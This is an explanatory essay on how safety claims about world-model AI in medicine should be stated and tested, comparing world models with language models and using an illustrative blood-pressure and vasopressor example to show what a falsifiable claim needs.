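# Evidence standards for safety claims about world-model AI in medicine and other high-stakes fields

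## What is a world model?

A world model is a learned model of how the state of something, such as a patient, a road scene or a machine, changes over time. A computer can run the model forward repeatedly to simulate a future. The idea comes from research on game-playing programs and robots, where a mistake in simulation does less harm than a mistake in reality. In the last few years researchers have applied it to medicine, for instance to forecast the course of a hospital stay or to generate scans of how a tumour might look after treatment.

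Much of the interest in world models rests on the claim that they would be more reliable than language models and other generative systems. Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub (2025) argue in *Beyond Generative AI* that generative systems can produce plausible but wrong output because they have no grounding in the physical and causal structure of clinical reality. They think models that learn how a patient's condition changes would be a better foundation for clinical decisions. In *World Models*, a survey of the whole field, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) make a similar case for machines that act in the physical world. The claim matters most, and needs evidence, where an error can injure someone. What counts as evidence depends on what a system takes in and what it predicts, and systems called world models differ considerably in both.

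### A patient over three hours

A patient in intensive care has a mean arterial pressure (the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat) of 62 mmHg, and the team wants it at 65 or above. Suppose a model has learned from past records that the pressure in patients like this one falls by 2 mmHg each hour, and that each dose step of a pressure-raising drug adds 5. The model predicts hourly pressures of 60, 58 and 56 over the next three hours without the drug. If the team gives one dose step each hour, the predictions are 65, 68 and 71.

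The state is the model's internal summary of the patient, here a single number. An action is anything a person or machine does that may change the next state, here the dose. The transition model is the rule that turns a state and an action into the next state. Each of the two series of numbers is a rollout, in which the prediction for the first hour becomes the input for the second, and so on. A planner is the part of a system that compares rollouts under different actions and picks an action; with a target of 65, it picks the drug.

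A planner need not pick that schedule. If the dose can change from hour to hour, two hours on the drug and one hour off give 65, 68, 66, which meets the same target with one fewer dose step. Whether the planner chooses this schedule depends on the objective somebody wrote for it, not on the transition model.

Real patients do not follow a fixed rule, so many world models predict a range of possible next states, with a probability for each. The usual notation is

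p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

which stands for the probability of the next state given the present state and the action. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models in healthcare*, write a rollout as the repeated product of this one term. For the three hours above:

p(s₁, s₂, s₃ | s₀, a₀, a₁, a₂) = p(s₁ | s₀, a₀) × p(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × p(s₃ | s₂, a₂)

In this product, the state at hour three depends only on the state at hour two and the dose given then. That holds only if the state contains everything from the past that is relevant to the future, and a single pressure reading does not. A patient who is bleeding and a patient with sepsis can both have a pressure of 62, but the same drug will affect them differently. So the model has to infer the state from incomplete observations, including the history, the laboratory values and the trend as well as the latest number on the monitor. Gaps in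 the record are also informative, because doctors tend to order a test when they suspect a change. Fan and colleagues cite a study of 272 common laboratory tests in two hospitals, in which whether a test was ordered, regardless of its result, correlated with survival for 86% of the tests.

Authors disagree about how many of these components a system needs to count as a world model. Zidan and colleagues require it to predict the response to specific actions, run for many steps, and inform some decision. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Medical world models*, also include actions in the core definition. Fan and colleagues require only an evolving, partly observed state and a learned transition that takes its own output as input, with actions added at the higher levels of capability. This looser definition fits the medical literature better, since many systems called world models there forecast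 events without taking any action as input. But under it, readers cannot tell from the name alone whether a system can answer a question about treatment.

### What the main designs predict

Every world model has a transition model, but what it predicts varies, and with it what an outsider can check against reality.

Modern work on world models begins with *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018), which distilled ideas Schmidhuber had been publishing since 1990. In its program for a car-racing game, an encoder compressed each video frame to 32 numbers. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, used those numbers and the driving action to predict a probability distribution over the next frame's 32 numbers. A controller with only 867 parameters did the driving, while the other two parts had about 4.8 million in total. Using only the encoder's numbers, the controller drove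 unsteadily and averaged 632 points. When it also received the recurrent network's memory, it averaged 906, just over the 900 that counts as solving the game. For another game, in which the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the model's own simulation, which they call a dream, and then moved it to the actual game.

*A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls the 2018 encoder memoryless because it compresses each frame by itself. This is like interpreting a blood-pressure reading without the one before it. The Dreamer models, from 2019 on, infer the state from the history. They also split the state into a deterministic part, which keeps what persists over time, and a random part, which captures uncertainty.

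That recurrent design is now giving way to others, even within the Dreamer family. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, which uses a transformer, the architecture behind language models, to predict compressed video frames from earlier frames and actions. The model learned from recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of methods for learning by reward that has since been revised, puts the recordings at about 2,500 hours. The researchers then improved the policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, using only simulated rollouts. The resulting agent obtained diamonds, a task of more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without any practice in the real game. This approach is attractive for medicine because nobody may practise on patients. However, the researchers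 could afterwards test their agent in real Minecraft as often as they liked, which is not possible with patients.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) predicts learned representations instead of pixels. An encoder turns video into a representation, which is a long list of numbers, and the model predicts the representation of whatever part is missing or comes next. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) explain in *V-JEPA 2* that a model predicting pixels has to account for details it cannot predict, such as every blade of grass in a field, as well as predictable and useful ones, such as the path of a moving object. They trained their encoder on more than a million hours of internet video. They then added a transition model that takes a robot arm's movements as its actions, and trained it on less than 62 hours of robot recordings.

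V-JEPA 2 also comes with a planner, which encodes a picture of the goal and randomly draws many candidate sequences of movements. For each candidate, it runs a rollout and measures how far the final representation is from that of the goal. It keeps the best candidates, draws new ones near them, and repeats the process several times. The robot carries out only the first movement of the best sequence, then the camera takes a new picture and the search starts again.

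If an encoder turned every input into the same numbers, predictions would be perfect but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse and are still working to prevent it as of 2026. *LeWorldModel* (2026) presents a small model, with 15 million parameters, that learns stably from raw pixels. Other features of JEPA matter more for safety claims. The original predictor returns one answer without probabilities, and *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that a probabilistic variant has so far passed only theoretical and toy tests. A clinician also cannot compare a predicted representation with a laboratory result until someone trains another model to translate it.

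Generative video models, by contrast, produce the picture itself in response to a user's controls. Several new ones appeared in 2026. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) generates up to a minute of video from one or more images along a camera path the user sets. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* turns text and image prompts into scenes that a user can explore and alter in real time. It can keep a scene consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as its predecessor, according to The Indian Express in *What is Genie 4, Google’s new world model that can simulate humans*. Only a small group of testers had access at its launch in October.

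Anyone can judge whether such a video is convincing, but a convincing video can still be wrong. Hafner and colleagues wrote in 2025 that controllable video models of the Genie 3 generation still struggled with the precise physics of interacting objects. Google DeepMind claims better physics for the new version. In medicine, related methods generate future scans of a tumour under treatment, and Fan and colleagues warn that such a scan can look plausible even if the treatment effect it shows is not real.

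Transformers trained on sequences of health-record events work much like language models, with diagnoses, prescriptions and test results in place of words. Given a patient's history, the model predicts the next event, adds it to the history, and predicts again. Delphi-2M, one of the larger examples that Fan and colleagues describe, was trained on data from 0.4 million participants in UK Biobank, a long-running British health study. It predicts the rates of more than 1,000 diseases and can generate health histories up to 20 years long. Such forecasts are comparatively easy to check by seeing whether patients later receive the predicted diagnoses.

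These models mostly lack a distinct representation of actions. Treatments are tokens in the same stream as outcomes, so the model learns that one drug tends to follow a certain diagnosis and that another tends to precede a death, without separating the doctor's choices from the effects of the disease.

### Simulators, twins, risk scores and language models

The blood-pressure rule is a very small world model if the 2 and the 5 came from patient records, but the same arithmetic is a mechanistic simulator if a pharmacologist chose those numbers from known physiology. In a mechanistic simulator, people specify the equations from known laws, and the parameters have a physical meaning. Fan and colleagues also describe hybrids, in which expert-written drug equations supply part of the transition model and a neural network learns the rest. The equations can rule out some physiologically absurd rollouts,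 but the hybrid also inherits any mistaken assumptions in them.

A digital twin is a virtual counterpart of one particular patient or machine, which its operators keep updating with new measurements from the original. Either a world model or a mechanistic simulator can make the twin's predictions. A world model that was trained on thousands of patients and runs once for a new patient is not a digital twin, because it isn't updated with new measurements from that patient.

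Risk scores are even less like world models. A risk score uses a patient's current data to estimate the probability of one outcome by some date, such as a 30% chance of death within 30 days. It doesn't predict a next state that could be fed back in, so it can't simulate how the patient changes over time. If it includes treatments at all, it includes them as one more fact about the patient. None of this makes it worse at predicting the one outcome it covers.

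Arguments for world models rely most on the contrast with language models, but that contrast is also the least clear-cut. A language model predicts the next token of text. Zidan and colleagues argue that such models generally lack a persistent representation of the state of the world and struggle to plan far ahead. Yet Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EHRWorld*, built a medical world model out of language models. They further trained three Qwen models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on records from a set of about 110,000 hospital stays.

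EHRWorld's state consists of the current time, the patient's demographic data, the diagnoses, and a list of everything that has happened in the stay so far. When a simulated clinician orders a blood test, the model generates a value for it. When the clinician gives a drug, the model returns no immediate result, but the program adds the drug to the history, where it can influence every later value. Then the clock advances and the loop repeats. The learned part is a language model, and the loop around it and the clinical data behind it make it a world model. The diagnoses in the state come from the discharge summary, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so a simulation of the first day can start with knowledge that nobody had on that day.

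Mu and colleagues argue that language models without this extra training simulate patients poorly because they fail to keep the patient's state consistent once interventions begin. They are comparing language models with and without the training. Liu and colleagues define a medical world model by its function, not its architecture, so a language model can qualify. *Reinforcement Learning* adds that when developers train a language model on its own simulated rollouts, the policy and the world model are the same network. The general claim that world models are more reliable than language models therefore has no clear meaning until someone names the two systems and the task.

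### Four levels of capability

Because the name covers so much, Qazi and colleagues sort medical world models by what they can do. Their four levels, each with the kind of sentence a system at that level could offer about the patient at 62 mmHg, are these:

- Level 1, forecasting: "Under the care this patient is receiving, the pressure will probably stay below 65 for the next three hours."
- Level 2, forecasting under a given action: "If the nurse gives one dose step each hour, the pressure will be about 71 in three hours."
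- Level 3, comparing alternative actions: "In three hours the pressure will be about 71 with the drug and about 56 without it."
- Level 4, planning or control: "Give one dose step now, measure again in an hour, and set the next dose from the new reading."

Forecasts from a Level 1 model, which takes no action as input, are easy to misread. As Fan and colleagues point out, the model predicts what happens under whatever care the records contain, not what happens to an untreated patient. In a unit where nurses treat every pressure below 65, the model could correctly forecast a rise from 62, but a reader who concluded that the patient needs no drug would be badly wrong.

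Anyone can run a level 2 model twice with different doses. At level 3, someone interprets the 15 mmHg difference between the two rollouts as the effect of the drug. Fan and colleagues note that this interpretation needs assumptions that accurate forecasts under ordinary care cannot confirm.

The action at these levels need not be a treatment. Fan and colleagues place EHRWorld at level 2, along with a system that predicts how a chest X-ray would look from another angle. Qazi and colleagues put most of the systems they reviewed at levels 1 and 2, fewer at level 3, and very few at level 4. The levels describe a system's function, not the quality of its evidence, so a level 4 system may have had far less clinical testing than a level 1 system, or none at all.

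Two terms from forecast testing apply at every level. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each patient in a group a 20% chance of a pressure below 65, about one in five of them should have one. External validation is testing a model on patients, sites or periods not used to build or tune it, as when researchers ran Delphi-2M, with its parameters unchanged, on the records of 1.9 million people in Denmark.

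## Why are world models expected to be more reliable, and do the arguments hold?

The best-known advocate of world models is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who left his post as Meta's chief AI scientist in November 2025. He introduced the JEPA design in a 2022 position paper, *A path towards autonomous machine intelligence*, arguing that a model wastes capacity if it has to predict every pixel. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that at the RAISE conference in July he explained why he thinks language models are a dead end. He thinks they will not reach human-level intelligence. But in remarks to Wired, quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*, he accepted that they are getting very good at writing code and will probably become useful in more areas. A system can fall well short of human-level intelligence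 and still check prescriptions reliably, so the claim that world models would be more reliable in medicine needs separate arguments.

Those arguments come mainly from two companies, AMI Labs and Nabla. AMI Labs (Advanced Machine Intelligence), where LeCun is executive chairman, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its website says it is building systems that understand the real world, have persistent memory, can reason and plan, and are "controllable and safe". Its partner Nabla sells an assistant that drafts clinical notes. In announcing the partnership, Nabla (2025) said world models would enable "deterministic, auditable decision-making", simulation to answer what-if questions, robust handling of continuous signals such as vital signs and scans, and a credible regulatory path for autonomous systems.

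Nabla and AMI have close ties. LeCun is a founding investor in Nabla, which gets first access to AMI's technology. Alex LeBrun, who co-founded Nabla, gave up its top job to run AMI but stayed on as Nabla's chairman. He and LeCun made their case to doctors in an interview at Nabla's conference. *What Is a World Model?*, in Offcall's newsletter for physicians, presented the subject as AI that supports clinical judgement without replacing it, a more modest claim than the autonomy described in Nabla's announcement.

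The companies' arguments may still be right, but no test results support them yet. Nabla's *AMI Raises $1.03B to Build World Models* (2026) repeats the company's promises and cites research only on the note-writing assistant Nabla already sells. LeMagIT's *Modèles monde* pointed out that AMI had no product or research results when it raised the money. LeBrun said at the time that the company was starting with fundamental research. He also predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world model to raise funding, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), a summary of a TechCrunch report, says that in September 2026 Michael Rabbat, who leads AMI's work on world models, still spoke of a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product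 plans.

### Do errors pile up token by token?

Each token that a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. Suppose each token has a probability e of being wrong, and one wrong token spoils the answer. The probability that an answer of n tokens contains no error is then

(1 − e)ⁿ

With e = 1%, about 37% of answers are free of error at n = 100, and almost none are at n = 1,000. Silicon Sands News' *TECH-EXTRA*, an investors' newsletter whose author promotes a rival approach, calls this accumulation of error the more technical version of the case against language models.

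The formula assumes that every token is equally risky, that errors occur independently, and that the model never corrects one. Other assumptions give very different results. If one answer in a hundred is wrong in every token and the rest are perfect, the error rate per token is still 1%, but 99% of answers contain no errors. If the model corrects nine out of ten errors, the effective rate falls to 0.1%, and about 90% of 100-token answers contain no errors. Tokens also differ in importance, since a wrong digit in a dose can kill a patient while a slip in a word like "the" does no harm.

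The best medical evidence on this point goes against the formula. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested 11 models on seven tasks. They count any misleading medical content a model generates as a hallucination. The best language model scored 87.6% in its basic form and above 97% when told to reason step by step. Step-by-step reasoning makes an answer longer, so by the formula it should have made the model less accurate. Kim and colleagues suggest that writing out the reasoning lets a model check its own work.

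Errors can also accumulate in a world model's rollouts. In the blood-pressure example, suppose a dose step adds 4 mmHg in this patient instead of the 5 the model assumes. The model predicts 65, 68 and 71, but the true pressures are 64, 66 and 68, so the error grows from 1 mmHg to 3 mmHg over the three hours. A world model may have the advantage of taking fewer steps, since this forecast takes three and a written one might take perhaps hundreds of tokens. A new reading from the monitor also corrects the state before the next rollout, though a language model can be given the new reading too.

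### What language models get wrong in medicine

A better argument for world models comes from the kinds of mistakes language models make. Physicians working with Kim and colleagues audited the remaining hallucinations and traced 64–72% of them to faulty causal or temporal reasoning rather than missing knowledge. Proponents would expect this from a system trained on a lot of text about disease that never learned how a patient changes from hour to hour.

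Still, the percentages describe the types of remaining errors, not their number. Even if most of a model's errors are failures of causal reasoning, that is little reason to replace it if it makes very few errors. A scoping review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, also advises caution with the 64% figure because it comes from one study and one dataset.

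Newer figures from a narrower task suggest that the main cause is instead missing information. In *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review*, a 2026 crossover study, a language model reviewed the same 213 prescriptions with and without added drug information. Without it, the model hallucinated on 42 prescriptions (19.7%), most often by giving wrong dosing advice or inventing drug interactions. With it, the number fell to 10 (4.7%). Most of these errors went away once the model had the relevant facts, without any change to its architecture. Eight of the remaining ten concerned drug interactions, mostly in prescriptions with more than two drugs, and those look more like failures of reasoning.

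An error rate of one prescription in 21 is still too high for a system working without supervision. But neither study ran a world model on the same cases, so they don't show whether one would have done better.

### Planning under constraints

Nabla writes that AMI's models will plan actions "under real-world constraints", with safety and controllability as design principles. This approach is attractive because the system cannot choose an unsafe act if designers can write down what counts as unsafe and the planner rejects every plan that breaks the rule. A language model has only learned a tendency to avoid harmful answers, which can fail.

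A safety rule about an action, such as a maximum dose, doesn't need a world model. Hospital software can block any order above the limit, whether it came from a planner, a language model or a doctor. A world model helps only when the rule is about an outcome, and then the rule protects the patient only to the extent that the forecast is accurate.

Suppose the pressure must be at least 65 mmHg at every hourly reading. The planner evaluates two hours on the drug followed by one hour off, predicts pressures of 65, 68 and 66, and accepts the plan. If a dose step actually adds only 4 mmHg, the patient's pressures are 64, 66 and 64. The plan breaks the rule twice, but the planner's records contain no violation. Designers can add a safety margin of a few mmHg, but to choose it they need to know how wrong the model tends to be. A planner that searches thousands of schedules will also tend to favour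 those for which the model predicts pressures that are too high.

### Determinism

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input. Nabla contrasts such systems with language models, which it calls "systems based on probability".

Determinism doesn't separate world models from language models very well. The Dreamer models deliberately include a random component, and the planner in V-JEPA 2 samples its candidate movements at random. A language model's output is, in principle, repeatable if it always picks the most probable token.

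Repeatability is useful in medicine because an investigator can rerun a case after an accident and see what the system did. But a repeatable model that estimates the drug's effect at 5 mmHg when it is really 4 will make the same mistake for every such patient. Probabilities are useful too. Doctors deciding how closely to watch a patient need to know that there is a 20% chance of a blood pressure below 65, which a single predicted value of 71 doesn't show. A deterministic program can compute the same 20% every time, so a system can be repeatable and still report its uncertainty.

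Calling a model "auditable" is a stronger claim than calling it "deterministic". An auditor must be able to tell which facts about the patient led to a decision, and that requires knowing what the numbers in the model's state represent.

### What has LeCun's group proved?

The most important argument for JEPA is that a model that leaves out the unpredictable part of sensor data, as AMI Labs intends, may learn the variables that drive events. In May 2026, LeCun and two colleagues published a proof of when this happens.

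*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) starts from a world with hidden variables z, such as the position and velocity of an object. An unknown process g turns these into data, such as a video frame, and an encoder f turns the data into a representation. The encoder succeeds if the combined map h(z) = f(g(z)) recovers z.

LeJEPA is a version of JEPA that trains the encoder with two objectives. Related inputs, such as neighbouring video frames, should have similar representations. And the representations as a whole should follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with the same spread in every direction, which prevents collapse. For their main result, Klindt and colleagues assume that the hidden variables are Gaussian too, that they are independent of one another, and that they change by the rule

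z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η

Here η is random noise, and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly each moment resembles the last. Under these assumptions, the best possible encoder satisfies h(z) = Qz, where Q is a rotation or reflection. The encoder recovers all the hidden variables but may mix them together, just as turning the axes of a graph mixes its x and y coordinates.

Suppose a hidden variable has a correlation of ρ = 0.9 between neighbouring moments. A faithful copy of it has the same correlation, while a quadratic distortion has a correlation of only 0.81 and a cubic one about 0.73. Training rewards similarity between neighbouring moments, so it favours the faithful copy over any distortion.

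Klindt and colleagues prove three further results:

- Among worlds with independent variables, additive noise and a distribution that stays the same over time, only the Gaussian one carries this guarantee.
- In a Gaussian world, slightly imperfect training leads to only slightly imperfect recovery.
- A planner working with the representation finds the same plan as one working with the true variables, if it knows the correct transitions and the costs do not change when the variables are rotated.

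Klindt and colleagues checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics, taking some standard background results as given. Under their theory, variables with other distributions in the same class can still be recovered up to a distortion that keeps values in the right order, so Silicon Sands News goes too far in treating the Gaussian result as a hard ceiling on the whole approach. They acknowledge that nobody can tell from observations alone whether the variables behind real data are Gaussian.

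The other conditions are more of a problem in medicine. A cost function that ignores rotation treats equally large deviations in any direction as equally bad, but clinicians treat a steep fall in blood pressure as an emergency and an equally unusual fall in cholesterol as less urgent. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) also calls this condition strong. Researchers with some labelled pressure readings can work around it by fitting a simple linear formula that estimates blood pressure from the representation, then using that estimate in the cost function. But the planning theorem as stated doesn't cover that case.

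The source of the data also matters. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on images of a simulated robot arm with two joints. When they drew the joint angles at random from a Gaussian, the representation accounted for up to 95% of the variation in the true angles. When they used recordings of an arm controlled by a trained policy, it accounted for no more than 50%. The recordings broke several assumptions at once, so the drop can't be attributed to any single one. Klindt and colleagues advise collecting data by something close to a random walk. Hospital records are much more like the recordings of the controlled arm, since doctors steer patients towards targets, and no ethics committee would approve changing drug doses at random to collect better data.

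The size of the state also matters. In another experiment, the world had eight hidden variables and the encoder had room for fewer. It recovered some well and the rest poorly, and it is still an open question what determines which ones it recovers well. A medical model with too small a state could lose a variable that a treatment depends on.

Most importantly, the main theorem doesn't include actions. It is about recovering variables from pairs of observations, and Klindt and colleagues say that the effect of actions must still be learned. The theorem therefore doesn't show that predicting representations captures what a drug does to a patient.

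Two of the three authors have since studied the mixing of variables in *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026). Their example is a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without disturbing a knife. If one number in the robot's state combines the positions of both, changing that number to move the cup can move the knife as well. A test of forecasting accuracy would miss this problem, because the state still contains all the information needed for accurate forecasts. Mixing variables would also hinder an auditor looking for the number that stands for blood pressure.

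To fix this, they rotate the representation until each of its numbers affects as few of the observed variables as possible. They prove that this separates the hidden variables if no two affect exactly the same observations and effects don't cancel out. Two hidden processes in a patient that affected exactly the same measurements would violate the first condition.

### Formal guarantees

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes going beyond good test results to build AI systems with a quantitative guarantee of safety. Such a system needs a world model, a safety specification that defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces either a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper bound on the probability of violating it.

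For the patient at 62 mmHg, the world model could contain ranges instead of single values, with the pressure falling by 1 to 3 mmHg an hour and each dose step adding 4 to 6 mmHg. With one dose step an hour, the pressure rises by 1 to 5 mmHg an hour. A verifier can then prove that the pressure will be between 65 and 77 mmHg after three hours, for any values within those ranges.

Dalrymple and colleagues define the guarantee as holding with respect to the world model. If the patient starts to bleed and her pressure falls by 6 an hour, the proof remains valid for the model but no longer applies to her. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for a model that covers every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, errs on the side of including too much, though it can be incomplete in other respects. But allowing for a wider range of effects can make a useful proof impossible. If the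 model allowed for falls of up to 6 an hour, the same dose could leave the pressure at 56, and the verifier could no longer prove anything useful about that dose.

The main difficulty is building an accurate world model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that real systems are open, complex and unpredictable, and that data is limited and confounded. A hospital ward has all of these problems. They also think it reasonable to expect that agents trained without an explicit model will become capable faster than researchers can build accurate models of the agents' environments. Under the formal method, whether the AI is safe depends on whether the model is right about patients, which only clinical data can show.

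### Do capable language models already contain world models?

Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind also offer a possible solution, which complicates the contrast between the two kinds of system. They prove that any agent good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, whatever its architecture. An outsider can extract that model by watching which actions the agent chooses.

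The extraction works a little like finding out what a gambler believes from the bets he takes. Suppose an outsider wants to know how often a certain action leads to a certain state. The outsider gives the agent a goal it can reach in either of two ways: the transition happens at most k times in n attempts, or it happens more than k times. The agent has to commit itself with its first move, and a competent agent picks the likelier option. By raising k until the choice flips, the outsider learns roughly what the probability is. If P is the true probability, n the number of steps in the goals, and the agent succeeds at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent, the error of the estimate is at most

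√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If a transition has a probability of 50% and the agent has δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 7.5 percentage points of the true probability for goals of 101 steps, and within about 2.4 points for goals of 1,001 steps.

If a language model drives an agent that meets these conditions, it contains a world model in this sense. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise notes that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one. The useful questions are then how accurate the implicit model is and whether anyone can inspect it. An explicit world model is easier to inspect and test, which is an advantage for safety work, but this doesn't make its predictions better. Nabla itself now talks of combining language models with world models.

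The theorem doesn't show that today's medical language models meet its conditions. Richens and colleagues prove that agents pursuing only immediate outcomes need not learn a world model, and a chatbot that answers one question at a time may be closer to that case. In their experiment, the extraction gave a low average error even though the agent failed completely at some goals. But the experiment used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and a hospital ward has far more states. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state, which doctors cannot do. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed that assumption and extended the result to agents that act partly at random. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British public funding body, paid for the work.

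Rare events remain a weak point. For a drug reaction with a true probability of 0.1%, the same agent with 101-step goals could be off by almost 0.5 percentage points, about five times the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent can do well at its goals without having learned such rare transitions. In medicine, these include the rare, severe drug reactions that a safety claim has to cover.

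## What must a safety claim say before it can be tested?

Proponents often state the case for world models in general terms. Qazi and colleagues, for example, write that such models could overcome the brittleness of current generative AI. No experiment could refute a claim this broad. If a world model gave worse advice than a language model in one hospital, a proponent could reply that it was an early version or that the patients were unusual. To make the claim testable, its proponents have to specify which models and patients it covers before they see the results.

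### Rewriting the claim

An AI system might, for example, advise doctors on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Doctors give them in septic shock, when an infection has lowered blood pressure so far that fluids alone cannot restore it. More than 40% of these patients die in hospital, according to *Artificial intelligence in health care* (2020).

Researchers at Imperial College London built the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors. It learned from past records which doses to choose, but it didn't learn to predict a patient's next state, so it isn't a world model. Its developers still had to answer most of the questions that a vasopressor adviser based on a world model would raise.

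Suppose someone claims that world models are more reliable than language models for treating low blood pressure. Hospitals use particular systems, so the claim has to name one and its version. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, retrained the AI Clinician with penalties for unsafe decisions. On the same patient records, the number of unsafe decisions it recommended fell from 20,079 to 18,929. The old figure no longer applied to the new version, and another update could raise the number. The claim must also state the intended use, because suggesting a dose to a doctor carries different risks from controlling a drug pump. Noradrenaline is the most common vasopressor in septic shock, so the claim might become "Version 1.2 of the adviser is more reliable than a language model at suggesting doses of noradrenaline."

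The claim must also specify a population and a setting. The AI Clinician learned from 17,083 adults with sepsis in a Boston database covering 2001 to 2012, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023). Its results there are weak evidence of how it would perform in a hospital in another country today. Some patients also need different treatment. Festor and colleagues note that people with a brain injury may need a high blood pressure, so advice that is dangerous for most patients could be right for them.

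The AI Clinician divides each stay into four-hour blocks, sorts the patient into one of 750 states, and suggests doses of fluid and noradrenaline for each block. Noradrenaline acts within minutes, so a test on four-hour blocks cannot establish whether hourly advice is safe. The set of actions also matters, because an adviser that can't suggest fluids may recommend more noradrenaline for a patient who mainly needs fluid.

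A time horizon covers both how far ahead the system forecasts and how long researchers keep counting harm. An AI adviser might keep blood pressure on target for three hours without improving survival. The original AI Clinician was trained to favour survival at 90 days. That outcome is closer to what patients care about, but it is much harder to attribute to any single dose.

Choosing which harms to count is harder than it looks. The traditional target is a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* points out that a single target doesn't suit every patient. Counting every reading below 65 as harm would therefore penalise some sensible decisions. Festor and colleagues instead used expert opinion and the literature to define four hazards. Two of them suit a vasopressor adviser:

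- leaving a patient with a pressure below 55 mmHg on no vasopressor and little or no fluid;
- giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient with a pressure above 95 mmHg.

The claim must then include a tolerable rate and its denominator. In the records that Festor and colleagues studied, clinicians left a low pressure untreated at 15,630 decision points, which is 54% of those with a pressure below 55 but only 1.6% of all 984,269. A developer who reports harm per decision can therefore lower the rate just by including more patients who are stable. Together, the two hazards made up about 1.9% of all the clinicians' decisions. This is a useful baseline, but the usual rate isn't necessarily a tolerable one.

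Human oversight also changes the rate at which hazardous suggestions reach patients. If the adviser makes 40 hazardous suggestions in every 1,000 and doctors reject 30 of them, 10 reach patients. If tired doctors on a night shift reject only 10, then 30 reach patients, even though the software is the same. A claim about the adviser alone and a claim about the adviser plus a doctor therefore need separate tests.

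With a comparator added, the claim could read as follows. The limit of 1% is invented for illustration.

> Every hour, version 1.2 of the adviser suggests a noradrenaline dose for adults with septic shock and no brain injury, and an intensive-care doctor accepts or rejects it. The adviser is used in four named hospitals that took no part in developing it. During the first 24 hours, the two hazards occur in at most 1% of hourly decisions. They occur less often than under usual care, and less often than when the doctor gets advice from a named, current language model with the same data and tools. No more patients die within 90 days than in either comparison group.

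This claim is much narrower than the original, but a study could now prove it wrong by finding, for example, that the hazard rate is 1.4% or that the language model does just as well.

### Choosing a comparator

The right comparator depends on the decision being made. A hospital deciding whether to use the adviser needs a comparison with usual care, while one that already plans to use some form of AI needs a comparison with a language model. A comparison with a simple rule, such as raising the dose one step whenever the pressure is below target, is also useful because a rule that works as well as the adviser would be far easier to check.

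A language model is a fair comparator only if it is current and has the same information as the adviser being tested. In the prescription study described earlier, most hallucinations disappeared once the model had drug information. An adviser with the full patient record would have a similar advantage over a language model that received only a short summary. The language model should also have the adviser's dose calculator and be subject to the same dose limits.

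Saeed and colleagues (2026), in *Medical World Model*, propose testing existing language models on this kind of task by asking them what will happen to a patient if the treatment changes. The results would show where prompting is enough and where a separate model of the patient is still needed. They also think language models should meet the same standards of evidence as any other system, however fluent their answers are.

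Published comparisons can be hard to interpret. Yang and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Medical World Model*, present MeWM, which simulates how a liver tumour would look after treatment. They report that it chose treatment protocols better than "medical-specialized GPTs". This would support a claim about world models in general only if the language models had equivalent information about the tumours and comparable training for the task. They also report that physicians' F1 score, which penalises both missed and wrong choices, rose by 13% when they used MeWM. That result concerns the benefit of assistance, and another kind of assistance might have helped as much.

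### Does the world model deserve the credit?

An adviser based on a world model may also have more training data, better sensors and stricter safety rules than the system it replaces. If patients do better, any of these could be the reason.

The AI Clinician shows how easily someone could credit the wrong component. Festor and colleagues counted 21,489 unsafe decisions by clinicians across all four hazards, compared with 20,079 by the original AI and 18,929 by the retrained one. The retrained AI improved on the original because the researchers added penalties, without using a world model. If they had added a world model at the same time, they might have credited it with the whole improvement. The result also needs some caution because the penalties targeted the same four hazards that the researchers counted, and no patient received the AI's advice.

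Researchers can separate these influences with an ablation, a test in which they remove or replace one component and measure what changes. Qazi and colleagues call for ablations that isolate planning and the use of actions in the forecast. For the vasopressor adviser, the main test is to replace the planner with a policy that uses no rollouts and picks a dose directly from the patient's current state, while keeping the data, sensors, dose limits and doctor's screen the same. Researchers have to train this policy on the same records and tune it as carefully as the planner, since a poorly tuned policy would make the rollouts look more useful than they are.

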